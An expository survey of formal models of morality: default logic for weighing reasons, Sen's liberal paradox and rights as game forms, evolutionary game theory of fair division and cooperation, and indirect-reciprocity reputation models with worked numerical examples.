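An extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of such a set of default rules, and everything that follows from them. *Reasons as Defaults*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an extension as using as many of the default rules as possible without inconsistency or unsupported conclusions.

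Suppose you promised to help your friend move, and on the morning of the move your daughter breaks her arm. One rule is "if you promised to help, help". Another, with higher priority, is "if your child is injured, take her to hospital". Both rules apply, but you can't follow both.

A set with only the promise rule fails, because the hospital rule defeats it. A set with both fails, because their conclusions conflict. The empty set fails because it leaves out the hospital rule, which meets all three conditions. The set with only the hospital rule works, so you should take your daughter to hospital. If she hadn't broken her arm, the same rules would have required you to help your friend. In standard deontic logic, a duty to help and a duty to go to hospital would have been a contradiction.

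If neither rule has priority, as with your promises to Ann and Ben, there are two extensions. In one you help Ann, and in the other you help Ben. Horty's framework allows two accounts of what you ought to do. On the first, you ought to do anything that at least one extension requires. You then ought to help Ann and ought to help Ben, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do both, because no extension contains both conclusions. On the second, you ought to do only what every extension requires, which is to help one of them. A utility function that ranks the two options equally agrees with the second account but can't represent the conflict, while a strict promise rule that permits nothing represents a conflict but gives you no guidance.

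Defaults also distinguish an overridden reason from one that doesn't count. If your daughter breaks her arm, your promise is still a reason to help your friend, which is why you should at least phone her. If your friend threatened you into making the promise, a further rule can exclude it as a reason. A utility function can assign helping a lower value than going to the hospital in both cases, but the lower value doesn't show whether the promise was overridden or excluded.

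In the hospital example, scoring the hospital 2 and the promise 1 would give the same verdict. But if the scores were added, three promises would outweigh a broken arm. Horty's priorities rank reasons but give no way to add them up, so the hospital rule defeats each promise separately and three promises still lose. That seems right for an injured child, but wrong when one reason is only slightly stronger than each of several others, since the weaker reasons together should sometimes win.

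Rules can also determine what someone ought to do after violating a duty. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a rule's conclusion about what one ought to do must be consistent with the facts. A manager ought to review a budget when we assume nothing about what she has done, but if she hasn't reviewed it, she ought not to submit it. This gives Chisholm's verdicts without ranking worlds, which weakens the argument that contrary-to-duty obligations require a ranking.

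But a ranking of worlds can emerge even in a model that doesn't assume one. José Carmo and Andrew Jones start from a function that specifies what is obligatory given each set of worlds one might be confined to. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) finds that in one family of these models, an obligation generally picks out exactly the most desirable worlds in the set.

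### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights often leave a decision to one person, even if others would prefer that she decide differently. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that turn everyone's ranking of outcomes into a ranking for society. He proved that no such rule can meet three conditions without sometimes producing a cycle. The rule must work whatever people's rankings are. If everyone ranks x above y, society must too. And at least two people must each have some pair of outcomes, intuitively a private matter such as what they read, on which society's ranking follows theirs.

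In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have a lewd man read it. The lewd man would most enjoy the prude having to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
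| Worst | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether the prude or nobody reads the book is the prude's business, so society ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it.
2. Whether the lewd man or nobody reads it is the lewd man's business, so society ranks the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it.
3. Both men rank the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it, so society does too.

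In Sen's example of a prude and a lewd man who could each read a book, the social ranking forms a cycle. Nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, which ranks above the lewd man reading it, which ranks above nobody reading it. No utility function can represent this ranking, because it would have to assign an outcome a number greater than itself. The cycle would disappear if each man cared only about his own reading, but then the men's preferences would be protecting liberty, rather than the rule. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people respecting one another's personal choices.

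Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights don't belong in the ranking. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society then chooses among the remaining outcomes. If the prude refuses to read the book, that rules out the outcome where he reads it. If the lewd man decides to read it, that rules out the outcome where nobody does. Only the outcome where the lewd man reads it remains, so society has no choice left to make. Nozick's approach differs from giving rights strict priority within a ranking, which can still justify violating one right to prevent two violations.

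Nozick's reply doesn't refute the theorem. Both men would still prefer the prude to read the book, so someone who thinks unanimous preference makes an outcome better should say that the men's rights have led to a worse one. Nozick can agree but deny that this entitles anyone to overrule them.

### Rights as permitted strategies

Kotaro Suzumura traces a formal version of Nozick's idea through Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden to his own work with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik. Suzumura, Gaertner and Pattanaik represent rights with a game form, which is a game that specifies outcomes but not how anyone ranks them. A person's right consists of the strategies she may use and limits on how others may respond.

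Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, use a counterexample to show that Sen's account of a right can conflict with what we ordinarily mean by one. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, set out the details. Two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Ann would like them to match, and Ben would like them to differ:

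| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both white | Ann white, Ben blue |
| Second | Both blue | Ann blue, Ben white |
| Third | Ann white, Ben blue | Both white |
| Worst | Ann blue, Ben white | Both blue |

They choose at the same time without knowing each other's preferences, and each wants to avoid their worst outcome. Wearing blue risks that outcome, while wearing white risks only their third-ranked one, so both wear white. But Ben prefers "Ann white, Ben blue" to "both white", and the two differ only in his shirt. On Sen's account, if Ben's right covers that pair, society must not end up with "both white" while the other outcome is available. Yet both chose freely, and nobody has violated Ben's right.

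If Ann had only a white shirt and Ben knew it, he would wear blue, and "both white" would not occur. It does occur when all four outcomes are available. No ranking can represent this pattern, for the same reason that none could represent the verdicts about the slices of cake. Even with the same preferences and shirts, the result would change if Ann and Ben each hoped for the best instead of guarding against the worst. Ann would still wear white, but Ben would wear blue.

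So a game form captures something that no utility function on outcomes does, namely who gets to decide. But it doesn't remove the conflict that Sen found. Give the prude and the lewd man a copy of the book each, and let the payoffs represent how each ranks the four outcomes, with the prude's first. Suppose the prude thinks it worst, and the lewd man best, if both read it:

| | Lewd man doesn't read | Lewd man reads |
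|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Prude doesn't read** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prude does better by not reading, and the lewd man by reading, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium only the lewd man reads. Both would prefer that only the prude read. They could sign a contract to that effect, but whether to permit that strategy depends on whether their rights include the power to sign them away.

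Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that we can always model rights as game forms without considering people's motives. An employer may fire a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Suppose the worker can practise Hinduism or Islam, and the employer then decides whether to fire him. We could permit the employer the strategies "fire him either way" and "keep him either way", and forbid "fire him only if he is a Hindu" and "fire him only if he is a Muslim". This works only because we can infer the employer's motive from what he would have done if the worker had chosen differently. Other rights don't depend on motives. For example, if you owe someone $50 and she demands it, you must pay, whatever your reasons for not wanting to.

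Whether someone has violated a right can also depend on preferences. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law lets women go out unescorted, and a husband intends to punish his wife if she does. Her payoff is 100 if she stays at home, 40 if she goes out unpunished, and 10 if she goes out and he punishes her. She would stay at home even if he couldn't punish her, so Pattanaik and Xu think he hasn't violated her right, though they are uneasy about him. If her payoff from going out unpunished were 120, she would be staying at home only because of the threat, and he would have violated her right without ever punishing her. One could reply that his plan wrongs her in both cases. But if Pattanaik and Xu are correct, we need her ranking of the outcomes to tell the cases apart, and the game form doesn't include it.

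A simpler model of rights, which economists call an effectivity function, lists only what each person has the power to bring about. Ben, for example, can limit the result to the two outcomes where he wears white, whatever Ann does. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, asks when this list captures everything about a game form that matters to rights, including the procedure people follow and their autonomy. The condition he finds can be read as a form of individual liberty and as a rejection of consequentialism.

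None of these models determines which rights people should have. Two flatmates could let each other play music at any hour, or let either demand silence after ten. Each arrangement is a game form with its own permitted strategies. Nozick would choose between them by asking what each flatmate is already entitled to. Flatmates who don't accept a theory of entitlements would probably rank the game forms by how well they would live under each.

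## How moral behaviour spreads in evolutionary game models

Most people pick up their habits from parents, friends and neighbours rather than by ranking sets of rules, and some habits spread while others die out. Evolutionary game theory models this process. Researchers use it to work out which behaviour persists in a population whose members copy successful behaviour or have more offspring because of it, rather than what a single agent should choose.

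The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses these models to study how norms of fairness and cooperation could have arisen. In *Evolution and the social contract*, Skyrms (2007) writes that the approach "does not tell you what to do". A payoff in these models is usually a number of offspring, but it can also be any kind of success that people imitate. In *Modeling Morality*, Veit (2019) notes that many of the same models can be interpreted both biologically and culturally.

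### Dividing a cake

Suppose you and a stranger come across a cake, and neither of you has a special claim to it. Each of you secretly writes down the share you want. If the two claims add up to more than the whole cake, neither of you gets any. Otherwise you each get what you claimed. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms reports an experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which pairs of people divided a dollar, and every pair split it evenly.

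Rational self-interest doesn't explain this. If the stranger claims two thirds, your best claim is one third, and then neither of you can gain by changing your claim alone. Any other pair of positive claims that adds up to the whole cake is also an equilibrium.

Two people who choose how to divide a cake before they know who will get which piece may still have no reason to split it evenly. If a fair coin assigns the pieces, as on Harsanyi's view, each person can expect half a cake on average from a 99–1 split, the same as from an even one. John Rawls would have them plan for the worst case, which does favour the even split. Skyrms asks why both should be so pessimistic, since an unequal division can't go against both of them.

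In a population where people keep meeting new partners, a strategy also has to do well against itself. If everyone claims 60 per cent, nobody gets any cake, and a newcomer who claims 35 per cent does better than everyone else. If everyone claims 30 per cent, a newcomer who claims 35 per cent again does better. A newcomer has nothing to gain only when everyone claims half the cake or everyone claims all of it. But if everyone claims all of it, nobody gets any, and a few people who claim 45 per cent will do better because they sometimes meet each other.

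The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made this test precise in 1973. Let E(s, t) be the payoff to someone who uses strategy s against someone who uses t. Then s is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy t, one of these holds:

- E(s, s) > E(t, s), so newcomers do worse against the majority than the majority does against itself; or
- E(s, s) = E(t, s) and E(s, t) > E(t, t), so newcomers do equally well against the majority but worse when they meet each other.

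Claiming half meets the first condition because a player facing someone who claims half gets half by doing the same, less by claiming less, and nothing by claiming more.

### The replicator equation

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists newcomers once nearly everyone uses it, but this doesn't tell us whether a population will ever get there. For that we need a rule for how the population changes. In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed what is now the standard one, the replicator dynamics:

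dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, Uᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy, and Ū is the average payoff in the population. If a fifth of the population uses a strategy that earns 0.4 while the population average is 0.3, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A strategy that nobody uses can't grow, because there is nobody to copy and nobody to have children.

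Skyrms often works with a cake game that has only three strategies. The modest claim one third, the fair claim half and the greedy claim two thirds. Each row gives the payoff to the person using that strategy:

| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Let m and g be the fractions of the population that are modest and greedy. If people meet at random, the modest always earn ⅓, while on average the fair earn ½(1 − g) and the greedy earn ⅔m.

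When almost everyone is fair, fair players earn about 1/2, modest players 1/3 and greedy players almost nothing, so any modest or greedy newcomers become rarer. Skyrms shows in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that this doesn't depend on the exact equation used to model evolution. Once more than 70 per cent of players are fair, they earn at least 0.35, more than anyone else. Their share of the population then keeps growing under any rule that makes the strategy with the highest payoff more common.

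But a population that is half modest and half greedy is stable too. The greedy meet a modest person half the time, so they earn an average of ⅔ × ½ = 1/3, the same as the modest. If the greedy become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less than 1/3, so their share of the population falls back to half. A fair newcomer gets half a cake from the modest and nothing from the greedy, an average of ½ × ½ = 1/4, which is less than everyone else earns, so fairness can't spread.

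Everyone does worse here than in an all-fair population, where people average half a cake. Even the greedy average only a third. The missing third of each cake goes to the referee, mostly because the greedy meet each other. This result also shows why evolutionary stability and the dynamics can suggest different outcomes. Claiming half is the only one of the three strategies that is evolutionarily stable by itself, yet the population can settle into a state where nobody claims half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the fit between the two approaches as imperfect at best.

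The outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies. If a third of people start with each strategy, the modest and the fair both earn 1/3 and the greedy earn 2/9. As the greedy decline, the fair begin to earn more than the modest and eventually take over. If half the people start out modest, 40 per cent greedy and 10 per cent fair, the fair earn only 0.3 while the others earn 1/3, and fairness dies out.

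In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran simulations in which people could choose from a wider range of claims. Between 57 and 63 per cent of random starting points led to everyone claiming half. When the prize was ten dimes, 62,209 of 100,000 runs ended with everyone claiming five. Another 27,469 ended with some people claiming four and others six, 8,801 with claims of three and seven, and the remaining 1,521 with more unequal claims.

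Fairness is more likely than not if all starting mixes of habits are equally likely. We have little reason to assume they are, because nobody knows what mix early societies had.

If people in the model sometimes try a new claim at random, the population occasionally leaves an unfair state. Peyton Young proved that as these experiments become rarer, the share of time the population spends in fair division approaches 100 per cent. But leaving an unfair state may take an extremely long time. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on claims of four and six dimes, a third claim six. Claiming five beats claiming four only if fewer than a fifth claim six, so 1,334 of the people who claim six would have to try five at about the same time.

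### Meeting your own kind

The models so far assume that people meet at random. Assortment means that users of the same strategy meet each other more often than they would by chance. Skyrms calls it correlation, and it matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When meetings are random, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners. Defecting gives a higher payoff against any partner, so defectors always do better and take over.

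Suppose that cooperating costs you c and gives your partner a benefit b. With probability r you meet someone of your own type, and otherwise you meet a random person. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators meet a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and defectors do so with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, however many cooperators there are. Cooperators therefore receive rb more than defectors and pay c, so cooperation spreads exactly when

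rb > c.

In the 1960s William Hamilton used what biologists now call Hamilton's rule to explain why animals help their relatives. Under this rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if the relative's reproductive gain, multiplied by the genetic relatedness r between the two animals, is greater than the helper's reproductive loss. For full siblings r is one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses.

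The rule in this form requires the cost of cooperating to be the same whatever the partner does. Tanya and Cinque's payoffs don't meet this condition, because each gains 2 by confessing if the other stays silent but only 1 if the other confesses. With these payoffs, cooperators can invade a population of defectors if r exceeds 1/3, but they take over completely only if r exceeds 1/2. If r is 0.4, the population settles with a third of people cooperating.

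Skyrms argues that every explanation of how cooperation evolves in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, including those based on kinship, groups or repeated play, works through assortment. In repeated play, for example, the strategy Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. Tit for Tat players keep cooperating with each other and soon stop cooperating with defectors, so most acts of cooperation are met with cooperation.

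In Skyrms's example, each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. After each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Two Tit for Tat players can then expect a total of 7.5 each, and two players who always defect can expect 5. If the two types meet, the defector can expect 7 and the Tit for Tat player 4. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and Tit for Tat takes over only if more than two thirds of people use it at the start. Repetition can therefore explain why cooperation lasts, but not how it began among defectors.

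Skyrms describes several ways cooperation could begin. In one, proposed by Arthur Robson, a few newcomers give a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who gives it back, and defect against everyone else. They do as well against defectors as other defectors do, and better against each other, so they slowly spread. Once everyone cooperates, it doesn't matter if people stop using the signal, because in the repeated game a defector does worse against Tit for Tat than another Tit for Tat player would.

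Assortment can also work against cooperation. Suppose two people in a rowing boat, each with a pair of oars, both want to reach the far shore. A rower gets 3 if the other person rows and 1 if not, while an idler gets 2 if the other person rows and 0 if not. With random partners, rowing spreads. But if rowers always met idlers, the idlers would get 2 and the rowers 1, so idling would spread. Biologists call this kind of behaviour spite, because each idler lowers its own payoff by 1 and its partner's by 2.

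Something similar happens in bacteria. One strain of *E. coli* reproduces less because it makes a poison that kills other strains. It can't invade in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of poisoners can take over in a petri dish. The mathematics that explains cooperation also explains how harmful behaviour can spread, and it doesn't show that either is better.

In the cake game, a little assortment makes fairness much more likely. Suppose people are paired with their own type one fifth of the time (r = 0.2) and at random otherwise. The greedy then meet each other more often, and a population of only modest and greedy people settles at 5/8 modest. A fair newcomer avoids the greedy with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.7 and earns 0.35 on average, more than the 1/3 everyone else earns. Skyrms concludes that every population with at least some fair people ends up entirely fair.

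### Bargaining with neighbours

People mostly deal with those who live nearby, which is one natural source of assortment. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated people on a square grid, where each played the ten-dime game with eight neighbours. After each round, each person copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. In more than 99.5 per cent of runs, everyone ended up claiming five dimes, after an average of about 16 rounds. The replicator dynamics took an average of 46 rounds to settle.

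To check whether the copying rule was responsible, the researchers gave everyone eight random new neighbours each round. The share of runs that ended in a fair outcome fell to about 68 per cent, so most of the effect came from keeping the same neighbours from round to round.

We can see why at the edge of a fair patch. People in the second row have only fair neighbours and earn 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. Someone just outside the patch who claims six gets nothing from his three fair neighbours and at most 5 × 6 = 30 from the others. His fair neighbours earn 35 in the same position. People at the edge therefore have no reason to copy him, and people outside the patch gradually start to copy those at the edge. When Alexander and Skyrms left out the claim of five dimes, the grid filled with claims of four and six. They then allowed rare experiments, and as soon as a very small clump of people claimed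 five, it grew to cover the grid.

*Divide The Cake*, a model in the NetLogo Models Library that anyone can run, simulates grazing animals that share patches of grass. The fair animals increase in number when movement is difficult.

Jason McKenzie Alexander's 2007 book *The Structural Evolution of Morality* extends this approach to other social networks and to games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alexander thinks the key to the evolution of morality is that people repeatedly face such problems in socially structured environments. Veit thinks moral behaviour emerges fairly robustly in these models, even when defectors are present. But only behaviour spreads on the grid, and O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that explaining a moral feeling such as guilt takes a further step.

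### When the greedy avoid each other

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, question the assumption that assortment affects everyone in the same way. They argue that people rarely divide a cake under a referee, so if the game is to represent ordinary life, it has to represent situations like agreeing how to divide the profits of a joint project. People who do this usually know each other and can choose their partners. Fair people would then seek each other out, greedy people would avoid each other because two of them get nothing together, and modest people wouldn't care who their partners were.

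Suppose only fair players assort, again by one fifth. Greedy players then meet each other no more often than chance, so the modest and the greedy balance at half each. A fair newcomer earns ½ × (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.3, less than the 1/3 that the others earn, so the unfair state is stable again. Skyrms's earlier result therefore depended on greedy players also meeting each other more often than chance.

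D'Arms and his co-authors found the same thing in simulations. When they then let greedy players avoid one another as strongly as fair players sought each other out, the set of starting points that led to the unfair state grew by roughly 67 per cent. It grew by about another 13 per cent when they also penalised players for being choosy, which did not affect modest players.

In reply, Skyrms accepts that arbitrary changes in who meets whom can change the result, as they can in almost any game. He shows that small changes don't, and he suspects that stronger partner choice of the kind D'Arms and colleagues describe would make the unfair state unstable again. He also notes that assortment arises on the grid without anyone seeking it.

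The grid shows where assortment could come from, but greedy people on it can't move away from each other. It seems a better model of farmers with fixed plots than of traders in a city, who can look for someone easy to exploit. Skyrms only claims to have the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice, and this objection doesn't refute that claim. A convincing explanation would need evidence about how people chose their partners while the norm was developing. It would also have to cover people whose positions differ, since an unfair state can become a convention in which members of one group always claim more.

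### Does the population maximise anything?

Evolution doesn't always lead a population towards whatever makes its members best off, so we can't describe the whole process with the average payoff alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Tanya and Cinque's payoffs and random meetings, cooperators earn 3x and defectors 1 + 4x when a share x of the population cooperates. Defectors always earn more, so x falls. The average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls with it, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

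The share of defectors is a function that rises throughout this process, but it measures only how close the population is to its final state, which we had to work out first. The Footian procedure similarly ranks outcomes by verdicts we already have.

Rock-paper-scissors doesn't even have a function like that. Let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let R, P and S be the shares of people who play rock, paper and scissors. On average, rock scores S − P, paper scores R − S and scissors scores P − R. If half the people play rock and a quarter play each of the others, paper scores 0.25 and spreads. As it spreads, scissors starts to score above zero, and later rock does too.

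1. The average payoff is always zero, because one player's win is another's loss. Each share therefore grows at a percentage rate equal to its own payoff.
2. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the product R × P × S never changes.
3. If all three strategies are present in unequal shares, the population therefore circles around the even mix and keeps returning to where it started.
4. A function that rose all along this path would have to be higher at the end of a lap than at the beginning. But the population is the same at both points, so the function must have the same value.

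Sen's cycle posed the same problem for a social utility function, except that here the cycle occurs over time. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes that in other games the replicator equations can even produce chaos. The process also does not always lead to an equilibrium. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) describes a game based on rock-paper-scissors with only one equilibrium. From almost every starting point with all strategies present, each strategy used in that equilibrium dies out.

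There is one important class of games in which average payoff can never fall under the replicator dynamics. These are games in which both players always earn the same as each other, as when two people either manage to meet or don't. In such games

dŪ/dt = 2 Σ xᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū)².

The right-hand side is twice the variance in payoffs between strategies, so it is positive until all surviving strategies have the same payoff. In other games the average payoff may rise, as it does with the rowers, but it is not guaranteed to.

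Even when the two players in each interaction always earn the same as each other, the population may not reach the highest possible average payoff. Suppose two friends each get 2 if they both go to the better café, 1 if they both go to the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. If fewer than a third of people go to the better café, those who go to the worse one earn more, and soon everybody goes there. The average payoff rises throughout this process but stops at 1, although it would be 2 if everybody went to the better café.

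### Fitness and utility

Evolutionary models start from payoffs, which have the same form as utilities. The table for the cake game assigns a number to each result, and game theorists could write down the same table for two rational players. Someone who thinks that utility functions are enough might therefore say that payoffs are just utilities under another name. But the evolutionary model adds a rule for how a population changes, under which strategies with higher payoffs spread.

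But the numbers in evolutionary models measure fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect to have, whereas utility represents preferences. Bacteria have fitness whether or not they prefer anything. Philosophers including Samir Okasha and Till Grüne-Yanoff have examined how far the two concepts are interchangeable.

Utility and reproductive fitness differ when people care about keeping their word. Suppose Tanya minds breaking her promise so much that she stays silent whatever Cinque does. If the original payoffs represent offspring, staying silent gives her 0 offspring instead of 1 when he confesses. In a population where people meet at random, promise-keepers like her die out, even though each of them always does what she most prefers.

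Conversely, cooperation can evolve in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if there is enough assortment, even though it remains rational to defect, as Elliott Sober pointed out to D'Arms and his co-authors. Suppose people play only once, with the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the Tit for Tat example, half of them cooperate, and r is 0.6. Cooperators meet a cooperator 80 per cent of the time and average 2.6, while defectors meet one only 20 per cent of the time and average 2.4. Cooperation therefore spreads, even though any cooperator would have earned 1 more by defecting against the same partner.

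Evolutionary payoffs also differ from utilities in scale. The unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary, but the replicator dynamics averages payoffs over the whole population, so everyone's payoffs must be on the same scale. The number of offspring is such a scale, since one person's child counts the same as another's.

Payoffs are harder to interpret when habits spread by imitation. People change how they share and keep promises many times in their lives, so differences in how many children they have can't explain most of the change. If they copy whoever is doing better, they must be able to tell who that is, and Grüne-Yanoff argues that it is often difficult to give such comparisons a clear meaning. People can see and compare amounts of money, but if payoffs represent money, a promise that cost Tanya a thousand pounds counts as a failure for others to avoid, even if she is glad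 she kept it.

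## Reputation models of how people judge one another

The evolutionary models so far leave out reputation. In real life, keeping a promise that costs Tanya a thousand pounds may also earn her a good name, and people with a good name get more help. Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for people helping those who have helped others. The help comes from third parties who saw or heard about what you did, rather than from the person you helped, as it does in direct reciprocity such as Tit for Tat. Indirect reciprocity can therefore work among people who rarely meet twice.

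These models contain two separate rules. A strategy specifies whom to help, and an assessment rule specifies which actions lead observers to judge a person good or bad. A population can therefore praise conduct that it doesn't practise.

### Judging people only by whether they helped

Under the simplest assessment rule, called Scoring, helping puts you in good standing and refusing puts you in bad standing. Suppose everyone judges by Scoring and uses the discriminator strategy, which is to help people in good standing and refuse everyone else. Carl has no excuse but refuses to help a neighbour move house, so he falls into bad standing.

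1. Carl asks Ann for help. She refuses because of what he did. Observers see only that she refused someone, so she falls into bad standing too.
2. Ann asks Ben for help. He refuses her and loses his own good name.
3. Ben asks Dora for help, and the same thing happens to her.

Each person takes on the standing of whoever asked them for help. An observer's mistake about Carl would spread just as a true report would. If observers sometimes misjudge people and are equally likely to err in either direction, half the population ends up in bad standing, however rare the mistakes are. If one judgement in fifty is mistaken and one attempt to help in fifty fails, only about a third of people are in good standing.

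Discriminators also do worse than people who help everyone. Ann avoids a loss by refusing to help Carl, but if the next person she asks refuses her, she misses a larger benefit. Helping everyone therefore spreads, and once most people do it, those who never help can exploit them.

Observers can prevent this by considering whom Ann refused. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) uses the term "justified punishment" for refusing someone in bad standing without losing one's good name. Two well-known assessment rules allow it:

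- **Standing:** someone in good standing loses it only by refusing a person in good standing. Someone in bad standing regains a good name by helping anyone at all.
- **Stern Judging:** you are in good standing if you helped a good person or refused a bad one, and otherwise in bad standing.

Under either rule, Ann keeps her good name, Ben helps her, and the damage stops with Carl. But if Dora helps Carl anyway, she keeps her good name under Standing and loses it under Stern Judging. If the next person Carl meets is also in disgrace, he has to help that person to redeem himself under Standing, but has to refuse under Stern Judging.

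### The leading eight

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for combinations of a strategy and an assessment rule that sustain cooperation in the donation game, in which one person can give up something to give another a larger benefit. A strategy could depend on the player's own standing and the partner's, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 strategies. An assessment rule could depend on both standings and on what the player did, which gives eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 rules. Of the 16 × 256 = 4,096 combinations, only eight, which researchers call the "leading eight", were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable.

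Under all of the leading eight, helping a good person is good, refusing a good person is bad, and someone in good standing may refuse someone in bad standing. Three cases remain open: a good person helping a bad one, a bad person helping another bad person, and a bad person refusing another bad person. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and each of the leading eight has a different one.

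An assessment rule resembles Dietrich and List's rightness function because both sort the acts available in a situation into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An assessment rule can also contain moral dilemmas. Under two of the leading eight, when two people in bad standing meet, each stays in bad standing whatever they do.

### A search of a million moral systems

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) extended the search by letting the assessment rule also depend on what the partner did. This gives 65,536 rules, or 1,048,576 "moral systems" when combined with the 16 strategies. The paper also replaced the donation game with three classes of dilemma. Let R be your payoff if both people help, S if only you help, T if only your partner helps, and P if neither does. The payoffs in the last column are examples.

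| Dilemma | Order of payoffs | Example | R, S, T, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Tanya and Cinque in their cells | 3, 0, 5, 1 |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | Two drivers can dig out a blocked road or sit in their cars | 5, 3, 6, 0 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone | 4, 0, 3, 2 |

Peña and colleagues consider only games in which two helpers together earn more than one helper and one refuser, so 2R > T + S.

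They give each moral system two scores. The cooperation index is the probability that a randomly chosen person helps, once the proportion of people in good standing has settled. The stability index for a class of dilemma is the share of possible payoffs at which the strategy earns strictly more than any of the other 15 would earn for a few people who switched to that alternative. They average this index over the three classes. A high average stability index doesn't imply much cooperation, since some systems in which nobody helps average 2/3.

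In the main calculation, 2 per cent of intended acts of help fail and observers assign the wrong standing 2 per cent of the time. For each class, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of payoffs at random and tested every system on them. A group of 1,024 systems was clearly distinct from the rest in being both highly stable and highly cooperative. The group remained distinct in all 16 combinations of error rates they tried, which went up to 10 per cent for each kind of error.

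These 1,024 systems all use discriminating strategies, in which people in good standing help good partners and refuse bad ones. Their assessment rules are also "consistent" with those strategies, meaning that if your partner has acted as the strategy prescribes, you are in good standing exactly when you have done so too. Scoring isn't consistent with the discriminator strategy, because Ann loses her good standing for the refusal that the strategy requires.

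Consistency determines only eight of the sixteen verdicts in an assessment rule. The other eight concern cases where the partner has departed from the strategy, and in each of these either verdict is consistent. Each strategy therefore has 2⁸ = 256 consistent rules, and the four discriminating strategies have 1,024 in total.

Consistency works because it makes good standing a reliable sign that someone follows the common strategy. Peña and colleagues prove that, if attempts to help never fail, an assessment rule is consistent exactly when followers of the common strategy are in good standing more often than users of any other strategy. Under an inconsistent rule, users of some other strategy are in good standing at least as often, so help goes to people who don't return it in the same way.

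### Why making amends matters

The four discriminating strategies differ only in what they prescribe for someone in bad standing. The table gives their stability indices under consistent rules when no attempts to help fail and observers' mistakes become vanishingly rare:

| Strategy | Whom you help when in bad standing | Prisoner's dilemmas | Snowdrift games | Stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Good people only | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
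| Contrite discriminator | Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Petulant discriminator | Nobody | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Obfuscated discriminator | Bad people only | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Only the contrite discriminator, who makes amends by helping everyone, has no weak class. To see why, suppose observers have wrongly put two drivers in bad standing, and the two meet at a snowdrift. Everyone else is a plain discriminator and judges by Stern Judging. A discriminator in this position stays in the car, as does the other driver. She gets P = 0 but regains good standing because she refused to help someone in bad standing. At her next snowdrift, she and a driver in good standing both dig, and she gets R = 5, for a total of P + R = 5.

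A contrite newcomer in her place digs alone and gets S = 3. Because he helped someone in bad standing, he stays in bad standing himself, and the next driver won't help him. He digs alone again, gets another 3 and regains good standing. His total of 2S = 6 is higher than hers, so contrition spreads even though observers disapprove of it. It spreads whenever 2S > R + P, which is possible only in snowdrift games, where digging alone is better than staying stuck.

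Conversely, a plain discriminator cannot invade a contrite population. When two contrite drivers in bad standing meet, both dig and regain good standing. Both then dig again with their next partners, so each earns a total of 2R = 10. A plain discriminator who sits in the car while the other driver digs gets T = 6 but stays in bad standing. The next driver leaves him to dig alone, so he gets S = 3, for a total of 9. Peña and colleagues assume that 2R > T + S, so the discriminator always does worse.

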